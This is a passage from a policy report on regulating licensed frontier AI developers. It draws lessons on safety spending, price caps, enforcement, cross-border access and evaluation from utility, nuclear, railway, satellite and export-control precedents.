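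The comparison with AI is also weaker because safety does less to protect a developer's revenue. At a reactor, much of the maintenance that prevents shutdowns also prevents accidents. An AI model, however, can help a fraudster without any interruption to service, and refusing the fraudster loses a sale. A developer therefore loses revenue from unsafe conduct only if someone detects it and acts. Hausman stresses that the nuclear result depends on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants. A similar power over AI would be a serious threat to developers, since a week's suspension would cost Anthropic about $1.3 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate of sales.

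Hausman also warns that the owner of a plant near closure might skip repairs because the owner has little future profit to protect. An AI licensee would be in a similar position with an older model that it had to keep selling at a capped price. Its best staff would be working on its newer model, so the safety authority should keep checking the old one until the licensee switches it off.

### Reliability under price caps

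A company under a price cap keeps the money it saves, even when it saves by letting quality fall. Brown and Sappington (2023) explain that suppliers in a competitive market have to keep quality up to keep their customers. Competition therefore protects buyers against slow answers, but it does little for third parties harmed by someone using the model.

The bias towards capital spending under cost-of-service regulation can also affect safety. Knowledge Problem's *Regulation and Utility Performance* points out that American electricity companies earn no profit on tree trimming, even though it prevents power cuts. An AI licensee under the same rule would have more reason to build a hardened data centre than to hire people to investigate misuse.

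Evidence from electricity regulation suggests that quality can suffer under a price limit unless the regulator also sets a quality standard. *Ontario's Failed Experiment (Part 1)* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2009) reports that the reliability of Ontario's electricity distribution declined over ten years of incentive regulation, which includes methods such as price caps. A decline in one province could have other causes, such as ageing equipment. The economists Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka compared American distributors in the 1990s and found that power cuts lasted longer under incentive regulation, but that quality standards could offset this effect.

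Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services*, studied 143 distributors in Latin America and the Caribbean between 2003 and 2019. After regulators introduced financial incentives for quality, the average time customers spent without power fell by 40 per cent and the number of interruptions fell by 45 per cent. Some of that improvement may have come from other reforms or investment in the same years. According to *Acting on Performance-Based* (2013), American price-cap plans often include separate targets for reliability and employee safety.

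These methods should work for the parts of AI safety that a regulator can measure, such as how quickly a licensee investigates a report of misuse. They are less useful against rare disasters, because an AI developer can neglect a serious danger for years without an accident, whereas an electricity distributor that neglects its network soon has more power cuts.

### Pacific Gas and Electric's pipeline

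On 9 September 2010 a gas pipeline owned by the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The explosion killed eight people, injured 58 and destroyed 38 homes. PG&E had an exclusive territory, and its prices included an allowance for maintaining its pipelines.

The state regulator's safety staff hired auditors to compare what PG&E spent on gas transmission and storage with the amounts included in its approved prices. *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (2012) gives the auditors' revised figures beside those of PG&E's expert.

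| | Auditors | PG&E's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Operations and maintenance, 1997–2010 | $40m below the approved amount | $19m above |
| Capital spending, 1997–2010 | $117m below | $262m above |
| Average return on equity, 1999–2010 | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Revenue beyond what the allowed return required, 1999–2010 | $435m | $479.5m |

The two sides disagreed mainly about how much spending the regulator had approved in certain years. PG&E's expert also counted the $22 million that the company spent responding to the explosion, but Harpster thought this money should not count as maintenance. Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* supports PG&E and criticises the audit's methods.

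Both sides agreed that the business earned well above its allowed return of 10.6 to 11.4 per cent. By the auditors' figures, the surplus could have paid for the missing work more than twice over. The Division of Ratepayer Advocates' *DRA Report on the Pipeline Safety Enhancement Plan* (2012) quotes the original audit's finding that PG&E had used the surplus for general corporate purposes. If PG&E's expert was right instead, the company spent more than the approved amount, and the pipeline was still unsafe despite the extra profit.

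The California Public Utilities Commission (2015) found 2,425 violations by PG&E, some lasting nearly 60 years. It also found that PG&E had put off some safety work that customers were already paying for. Many of the violations concerned missing records. As early as 1981, PG&E was slow to stop a gas leak in San Francisco because inaccurate records kept it from finding a valve.

A later audit by the same firm found that PG&E had also spent too little on the safety of its smaller distribution lines, according to the Consumer Federation of California's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds*. The auditors could not say exactly how the company had used the money instead. PG&E disputed some of the findings, as Claims Journal (2013) reported.

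PG&E is the most worrying precedent for a closed club, because it was protected and its customers could not easily replace it. A valuable franchise gives its owner little reason to be careful if the owner doubts that anyone will take it away. PG&E kept its territory after the San Bruno pipeline explosion, and again after it filed for bankruptcy in 2019 over wildfire claims. The comparison is less exact on timing, because pipes last for decades and a company can postpone work for years before anything breaks, whereas a frontier model lasts for months. But a developer could carry the same understaffed monitoring team from one model to the next.

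### Recovering safety costs from customers

A regulator could let licensees add all their safety spending to the price, but it would have to decide what counts as safety. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. If a licensee with sales of 10 quadrillion tokens a year relabelled $500 million of such research as safety spending, it could charge 5 cents more per million tokens without doing anything new. The regulator should therefore allow the addition only for costs that are hard to mislabel, such as outside evaluators' fees, protection of the weights and the pay of staff who investigate misuse. Research that serves both safety and sales can go into the ordinary price calculation.

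Full cost recovery also encourages inflated costs, since a licensee that passes on every dollar has no reason to bargain with its suppliers. Regulators often limit this by comparing companies' costs, but the AI licensee with the lowest costs may be the one that takes the least care over safety.

Customers may also pay twice for the same work. After the explosion, PG&E planned to spend $285.9 million on organizing its pipeline records and asked customers to pay $222.8 million of it. The Division of Ratepayer Advocates objected that earlier prices had already covered record-keeping. An AI licensee that had neglected its monitoring could make the same request after an accident, but its owners should pay for the skipped work.

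### Refunding unspent money

A regulator can instead set aside a safety budget that the licensee must either spend or refund. California used a version of this for another utility, Southern California Edison. The company had to return any reliability money it did not spend, and it could not charge customers extra if the work cost more than planned. The regulator added that Edison had to do whatever safety required, even if the money ran out.

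Under such a rule, a licensee with a $400 million budget gains nothing by spending only $300 million. But it has no reason to spend the money well, and may rush in December to use up what remains. It could also charge work it would have done anyway to the budget, and spend less on safety elsewhere.

PG&E's later record shows that reporting alone is not enough. Utility Dive reports that when the regulator raised PG&E's gas revenue by almost $193 million for 2015, it used special accounts, orders and reports to make sure the company spent the money as intended. For electricity, PG&E must now publish how much it spends on safety work and how much of the work it completes. The Public Advocates Office (2025), which represents customers, found in those reports that PG&E had spent about $101 million less than approved on replacing worn power lines between 2020 and 2024. PG&E also overspent on emergency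 repairs, by about $220 million in 2024 alone. The company says closer inspections found more lines in urgent need of replacement. The AI regulator should therefore check the work as well as the spending, and have the power to order a licensee to finish the work.

### Safety standards that do not depend on price

The nuclear and electricity evidence both support a minimum safety standard that applies whatever the licensee earns. The safety authority would decide which tests, monitoring and security a model needs, and suspend any model that lacked them. The price regulator would have to include the reasonable cost of meeting the standard in the price limit. Otherwise it could keep prices low by assuming that safety was cheap. If the authority tightened the standard between price reviews, the regulator should adjust the limit at once, or the licensee would have a financial reason to resist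 every improvement.

Safety standards can only require what the authority knows how to describe and check, and methods for testing frontier models change quickly. A licensee under a tight price limit may meet the standard but drop research that would have revealed a new danger. The authority could pay for some of that research with a levy on all licensees and publish the results that are safe to share.

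### Rewarding a clean record

Raising a licensee's allowed return after a safe year and cutting it after an accident would be a poor way to reward care, because serious accidents are too rare to show much about how careful a licensee is. If a careful licensee has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 4 per cent chance, their chances of a clean record over ten years are 82 and 66 per cent respectively. The careless licensee would probably collect the full reward for the whole decade.

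Minor incidents are more common, but a company can hide them. French law requires nuclear plants to report safety incidents, but *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear* notes that a manager whose pay depends on the plant's record can still lose money by reporting one.

A regulator could avoid this problem by basing each licensee's allowed return on tests the regulator runs itself. It might send disguised requests for help with a cyberattack and measure how many the licensee catches. Any penalty for an incident should be much larger if the licensee concealed the incident than if it promptly reported it.

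Fines can also be too small to matter. In 2015 the California regulator imposed penalties of $1.6 billion on PG&E, equal to the company's earnings for the previous year. The regulator's president nevertheless complained that PG&E was so large that it could shrug off financial penalties (Knickmeyer, 2015, *California regulators vote to penalize PG&E $1.6 billion*). Of the total, $850 million was for pipeline safety work at shareholders' expense. PG&E could not add most of this work to its rate base, so it earned no profit on that portion. A regulator could likewise make a negligent AI licensee fund safety work at its shareholders' expense, which would improve safety more directly than a payment to the treasury.

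### Cheaper models and the load on monitoring

Lower prices also lead customers to use models more, so safety staff have more to monitor. In the earlier market with three licensees, customers bought 40 units at the cartel's price of 60 and would buy 66.5 units at 33.5, the price that just covered all costs. If suspicious requests grew in proportion, a safety team just large enough to investigate all of them at the higher price could investigate only 60 per cent at the lower price.

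The regulator can avoid a shortfall in monitoring funds by including the cost of monitoring in the price of each unit. If monitoring costs 1 per unit, the licensee collects 40 for it at the higher price and 66.5 at the lower price, where a fixed budget of 40 would fall short by 26.5. A fixed budget is better suited to testing a model before release, which costs about the same however many people later use the model.

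If prices fell, the number of dangerous users would probably grow more slowly than total use. A gang that expects to steal millions will pay the cartel's price, but a small firm that wants help sorting invoices may not. Suppose a lower price raises the number of customers from 10,000 to 16,600 but the number of dangerous ones only from 10 to 11. If the licensee's checks wrongly flag 2 per cent of harmless customers, false alarms rise from about 200 to about 330, and the licensee has to clear each one. Spam and other crimes that need huge numbers of requests are an exception, because a lower price makes them more profitable.

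Some of the extra customers would come from open-weight models, which criminals can run unmonitored. When these customers move to a licensed model, the licensee has more requests to monitor, including some that nobody could have monitored before. A regulator would need to know where new customers came from to judge whether a price cut had made misuse harder or easier to detect. Licensees could find out by asking new business customers which model they had used before.

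## Enforcing the rules across borders

Price limits, access duties and safety standards all depend on information that the licensees hold. A licensee could break any of them by moving costs between its accounts, slowing a rival's requests or making customers afraid to complain. Evidence on enforcement comes from other regulated industries, two older international supply schemes and American export rules.

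### Accounts, inspectors and quick orders

The regulator first needs separate accounts for each licensee's model business and its application business. The application business would pay the same price for model use as outside firms, and the accounts would show whether it could survive at that price.

The regulator must also write rules for dividing shared costs. Suppose a licensee spends $18 billion a year running a model that processes 10 quadrillion tokens, and its own coding tool uses 20 per cent of them. Outside customers should bear $14.4 billion, or $1.80 per million tokens. If the licensee assigns only 10 per cent of the cost to its coding tool, outside customers bear $16.2 billion and pay 22.5 cents more per million tokens.

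Accounting rules alone did not stop affiliates from overcharging regulated companies in American telephony. In 1990 the Federal Communications Commission penalised the regional telephone company NYNEX because an unregulated affiliate had overcharged NYNEX's regulated companies for supplies by more than $100 million. An AI regulator should therefore appoint the auditors itself and let them compare the accounts with server records.

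Inspectors need access to those records and to internal messages, wherever the licensee stores them. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that a draft European procedure for AI investigations would protect the information inspectors collect by letting the companies see case files only through outside advisers. The draft would also restart the five-year deadline for fines at each of six investigative steps, up to ten years in total. A long deadline helps the regulator punish a licensee, but it doesn't help a downstream firm that will run out of money in three months.

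Reading server records requires engineers whom the licensees also want to hire. Employing a hundred at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. A levy on the licensees could easily pay for that.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for Congress to create one expert agency for safety testing, competition and data protection. One agency could share its engineers between these tasks, but it could also trade safety against price without anyone outside noticing. If governments choose a single agency, separate officials should decide safety and price questions and publish their reasons.

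A customer that has been cut off also needs an order within days. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft US federal bill under which a court could block a model for 45 days on safety grounds. An access regulator could have the opposite power, to keep supply going for 45 days while it investigates. The customer would have to show a plausible breach and serious harm to its business. The regulator should not use this power where the licensee's safety unit has suspended the customer, because the cleared reviewer handles those disputes.

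Many customers will still not complain about a supplier they depend on. Britain has faced a similar problem with supermarkets, whose suppliers fear losing shelf space if they complain. Since 2013 an official called the Groceries Code Adjudicator has policed how the largest chains treat suppliers. The adjudicator may not reveal who complained without that person's consent. The adjudicator also surveys suppliers every year, so a firm can report a problem without starting a case.

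A complainant's identity is harder to keep secret in AI, because a complaint about an unusual use may point to the only firm with that use. The regulator should therefore be able to open cases without a complaint and examine many customers' records at once. The licence could also presume retaliation if a licensee worsened a customer's terms within a year of a complaint, unless the licensee proved another reason. Some firms would complain just to gain that protection, so it should not cover price changes that apply to all customers.

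### How published prices raised the cost of concrete

The sample AI neutrality statute would make developers publish all their prices and discounts. A Danish experiment shows how this can backfire. In October 1993 Denmark's competition authority decided to publish the actual prices individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete. Their list prices were already public, but they gave confidential discounts that averaged about 25 to 31 per cent in the published data. The authority hoped that buyers who could see the discounts would bargain harder.

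Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard studied the result in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* (1997). The authority collected invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 production sites in three regions. It published each site's list price, average price and average of its five lowest prices, usually about three months late. Average prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 per cent.

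The change was clearest around Aarhus, Denmark, where four sites served most of the market. Prices rose by 20 to 25 per cent between April and July 1994, after the first figures were published. Before publication began, the sites' prices varied by up to 30 per cent around their average. By the end they varied by 2 to 4 per cent, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

Albaek and colleagues checked for ordinary causes. Construction was recovering, but concrete output in 1994 was still below its 1991 level, and the plants had plenty of spare capacity. Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement became cheaper. The most likely explanation is that each firm could now see when a rival undercut it and respond, so undercutting was no longer profitable.

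The study has no comparison group, because the researchers could not get prices from before 1994 or from places where the authority published nothing. The timing and the convergence in Aarhus still make a fairly strong case. Albaek and colleagues also cite two studies of American railways that found freight rates rose after Congress made railways disclose contract terms. The Danish authority stopped publishing in 1996, noting that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because they had risen.

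Like the concrete market around Aarhus, a club of AI developers would have few sellers and no newcomers. AI developers also publish list prices and negotiate privately with large customers. But concrete of a given grade is the same everywhere, while AI models differ and change every few months, which makes it harder for licensees to agree on matching prices. Publishing prices also benefits buyers, and Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, note that economists often disagree about its overall effect.

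A licence could require developers to file every contract with the regulator but publish only their maximum prices and the conditions for each discount. This would keep most of the benefit of full publication. A customer could ask the regulator whether any similar firm paid less, and the regulator could order a refund without naming that firm. The regulator could also publish average discounts six months later, when customers would already be replacing the models covered by many of the contracts.

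Even with confidential filing, the non-discrimination duty can also discourage licensees from cutting prices to win each other's customers. Suppose a licensee sells 100 units at $10 that cost $4 each to supply, and an offer of $8 would win 20 more units from another licensee. Giving the discount only to the new customers would add $80 in profit. If the licensee had to give every customer the same price, it would also lose $200 on its existing sales, so it would not make the offer. The licence could allow a short introductory discount for any customer that switches, although existing customers would temporarily pay more than new ones.

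### Whom the railway commission served

Regulators can also help a cartel by coming to see the industry's interests as their own. The best-known example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate American railways. Before then, railways had repeatedly agreed on freight rates, then broken the agreements by secretly giving large shippers discounts. The new law banned agreements to share traffic or revenue but also made railways publish their rates and keep to them.

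The economist Paul MacAvoy, in *The Economic Effects of Regulation* (1965), found that grain rates from Chicago to the east coast rose and became steadier in the years after the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. Price cutting returned when court decisions in 1897 weakened the Interstate Commerce Commission. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that many railway executives had wanted federal control because they could not restrain each other. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway executive not to seek the Commission's abolition. Olney thought the Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and would become friendlier to railways over time.

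The Commission later acted against the railways' interests, so capture alone doesn't explain its record. Congress gave the Commission power over maximum rates in 1906, and in 1911 the Commission refused the railways a general increase. Another historian, Albro Martin, argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that such refusals deprived the railways of investment. The Commission also made them keep running unprofitable lines, and several large railways were bankrupt by the 1970s.

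The evidence of capture is stronger for the rules on entry. From 1935 the Commission also regulated interstate trucking, and a new trucking company generally had to show that the public needed its service, often over the objections of railways and established truckers. Truckers bought and sold operating permits for large sums, which suggests that keeping others out was profitable. In 1948 Congress overrode President Truman's veto and exempted carriers from antitrust law when they set rates together, if the Commission had approved their procedures.

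The Commission seems to have favoured different groups at different times, but its control of entry regularly protected existing companies. Such protection is the greater danger for an AI club, because every licensee gains if the authority finds the next applicant unsafe. The officials who set prices should have no say over new licences, and the safety authority should publish its reasons for rejecting an applicant. A publicly funded advocate for downstream firms, with the right to appeal the regulator's decisions, would make officials answer to someone besides the licensees.

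Governments should also be wary of letting the industry run its own regulator. Hassabis proposed a self-regulatory body for AI last summer, modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws Congress passed and works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Without similar supervision, an AI body would leave licensees to judge their own prices and any new competitor's application to join them.

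### Intelsat and the nuclear fuel bank

In a multilateral club, a licensee's home government would usually have the most power over it and the most reason to protect it. Firms in other member countries would need a promise of supply that does not depend on that government's goodwill. Two international bodies have made such promises.

Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation, at first owned nearly all the satellites that carried international calls and television. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)*, which took effect in 1973, made it Intelsat's prime objective to provide satellite capacity "on a non-discriminatory basis to all areas of the world". Intelsat had to charge every applicant the same rate for each type of use.

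The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns the fuel bank, a stock of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. Supporters wanted to give countries a reason not to build their own enrichment plants, which can also make material for nuclear weapons. According to the IAEA, a country can buy from the bank only as a last resort.

| | Intelsat before privatisation | IAEA fuel bank |
|---|---|---|
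| Who could buy | Telephone companies and agencies in member countries, and users elsewhere | IAEA members whose power-reactor fuel supply has failed and who cannot buy elsewhere |
| Conditions | Approved ground stations and payment of the uniform charge | Safeguards in force, no diversion found, no safeguards issue before the IAEA's board, and payment of the full restocking cost |
| Who decided | A board set charges, and arbitrators could settle legal disputes | The IAEA's director general applies criteria that the board approved |
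| Use of the promise | Every day for decades | No requests reported since it opened in December 2019 |

Intelsat is the better model for everyday access. Its members paid for the satellites roughly in proportion to their use, so most were both owners and customers. Board votes were weighted by investment, but the treaty capped any one member's share of the vote at 40 per cent, which limited American control. Members seem to have made little use of formal arbitration, perhaps because they could settle most disputes on the board. An AI club with mostly American licensees might need a similar voting cap.

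The uniform charge also depended on protection from rivals. Busy Atlantic routes helped pay for quiet ones to small countries, so a newcomer could profit by serving only the busy routes. Members had to consult Intelsat before using a competing international system, partly to protect Intelsat's finances. From the late 1980s, private satellites and undersea fibre cables weakened that protection. An AI club would have less trouble keeping charges uniform, because a licensee can serve Nairobi and New York from the same data centre at nearly the same cost.

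Intelsat's fair wholesale charge did not guarantee a fair final price, because until 1999 American telephone companies generally had to buy its capacity through one company, Comsat, which added its own margin. An AI licence should let foreign firms buy directly from the licensee, so that they do not have to pay a national reseller's margin.

Intelsat became a private company in 2001, and a small intergovernmental body, ITSO, now oversees its remaining public duties. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) describes an amendment that protects member governments' interest in the company's radio frequencies if the company gives them up, uses them contrary to the agreement or declares bankruptcy. An AI club could similarly make supply duties pass to whoever bought a licensee or took over its models.

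The club can learn most from the fuel bank's conditions. The bank can refuse a buyer only on published criteria set before the crisis, most of which concern safeguards rather than politics. Buyers also agree not to enrich the fuel further, reprocess it or re-export it without the IAEA's consent. A downstream firm could accept similar limits, such as monitoring and a ban on distillation, in return for assured supply.

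The founders of the IAEA fuel bank could not get countries to renounce enrichment in exchange for fuel. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* reports that early versions with such a condition angered developing countries, so the final plan expressly preserved the right to build enrichment plants. The board then approved it by 28 votes to none, with Argentina, Brazil and South Africa among six abstentions. A closed AI club would ask for more than the fuel bank did, because firms outside it would have to give up building frontier models. Their governments could reasonably demand a stronger promise of access in return.

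Nobody can tell from the record whether the fuel bank would keep its promise in a crisis. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports, citing the plant that stores the uranium, that there have been no requests for it. That could mean the promise deters suppliers from cutting countries off, or only that the fuel market works well. The planners expected requests to be rare.

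Copying the bank by storing a model in a neutral country would work badly, because the model would soon fall behind the frontier and give thieves another target. Each licensee could instead reserve some computing power for customers cut off by another licensee's government. This backup fails if every licensee is under the same government's jurisdiction. Other members might therefore insist on a licensee outside American jurisdiction, even though an extra developer adds some safety risk.

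### Foreign customers under American export controls

In June 2026, an American export order interrupted access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, showing how quickly a home government can stop supply. The order covered every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic shut off all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider controls for checking users' nationality.

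A nationality test is almost unworkable for business customers, because a software company in Munich or Seattle may employ engineers from 25 countries. Nationality is also a poor measure of danger, since the test would exclude a German hospital but admit an American criminal.

The American rule of 19 November 2026 on remote use of chips instead depends on which companies use them. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip power. That is roughly equal to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022.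 Data centres that already supplied more than this have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule changes the department's 2009 policy that renting out computing power was not an export. The department had also long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they could not download it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the new rule narrows this position without entirely reversing it. An ordinary API customer would fall far below the threshold. A very large customer with a Chinese parent might reach it if officials treated model use as computing power supplied "for" that customer. The club's agreement should settle whether model use counts this way before firms build businesses that depend on the answer.

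Members can require equal access and still apply a headquarters test if they all agree on which countries to exclude. A licensee would then owe the same service to firms from any member country and none to firms headquartered in a country on the common list. Without a common list, a Japanese licensee might have to serve a company that an American licensee must refuse, and the company would buy from the Japanese licensee.

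Another part of the November rule conflicts more directly with equal access. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand but exempts qualifying customers with American headquarters. An American company in Singapore can therefore get chips more easily than a Singaporean one. The government worries that chips may be diverted to China, and American parent companies may be easier to hold responsible. But if Singapore joined the club, a similar exemption for model access would give American downstream firms an advantage over local rivals.

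The rule also removed the special export category for model weights that the previous administration had created. Foreign access remains insecure because officials could still stop supply with an individual order, as they did in June. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that officials lifted the June restrictions through informal negotiations, which leave a foreign customer little to appeal against.

Members could agree that a government issuing an emergency order against another member's firms must give that member's government its reasons confidentially, and that the order expires after 30 days unless a joint panel renews it. If the model itself was dangerous, the order would have to cover domestic customers too. The United States might refuse to let a panel review its security decisions. In 2022 it rejected World Trade Organization rulings that its steel and aluminium tariffs did not qualify for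 the security exception. A weaker agreement could leave the order in force but require the government that issued it to compensate customers in other member countries if the panel found the order unjustified.

### Judging the scheme after two years

Before they close the club, governments should set the tests of success and measure each one for a year. The thresholds below are proposals, and other clubs might need different ones.

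| Indicator | Reading after two years that would count as failure |
|---|---|
| Licensees' combined return on capital, from audited accounts | More than 5 percentage points above the normal return, including an allowance for failed projects |
| Price of a fixed set of tasks, compared with the full cost of supply | The mark-up over cost is higher than before the club closed |
| Independent firms' share of sales in markets where licensees also sell applications | A fall of more than 10 percentage points that customers do not attribute to better products |
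| Response times for outside firms and the licensees' own products | A measurable disadvantage for outside firms in two successive quarters |
| Appeals against refused access | More than a fifth succeed, or more than a tenth miss the deadline |
| Disguised dangerous requests that licensees catch | A fall of more than 2 percentage points |
| Anonymous survey of downstream firms | More than a tenth kept quiet about a breach because they feared retaliation |
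| Waiting times for customers in other member countries | More than 50 per cent longer than for domestic customers with the same use |
| Applications for new licences | Any rejection without a published safety reason |

The threshold for dangerous requests assumes about 1,000 test requests in each period and a detection rate near 95 per cent. Under those conditions, chance alone would rarely lower the rate by 2 points. Tests should become harder as models improve, so the regulator should repeat some old ones to keep the results comparable.

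The table omits falling prices because the price of a fixed level of AI ability was already dropping quickly in the open market. It also omits low complaint numbers, since customers who don't complain may be satisfied or afraid.

An independent auditor should take the measurements, because the regulator would otherwise be assessing its own work. If licensees catch fewer dangerous requests, governments should treat the scheme as failing even if prices are low, and fix the safety controls before tightening the price limit again. If safety has not declined but licensees still earn large rents, governments should consider licensing any applicant that meets the safety standard before adding more price rules.
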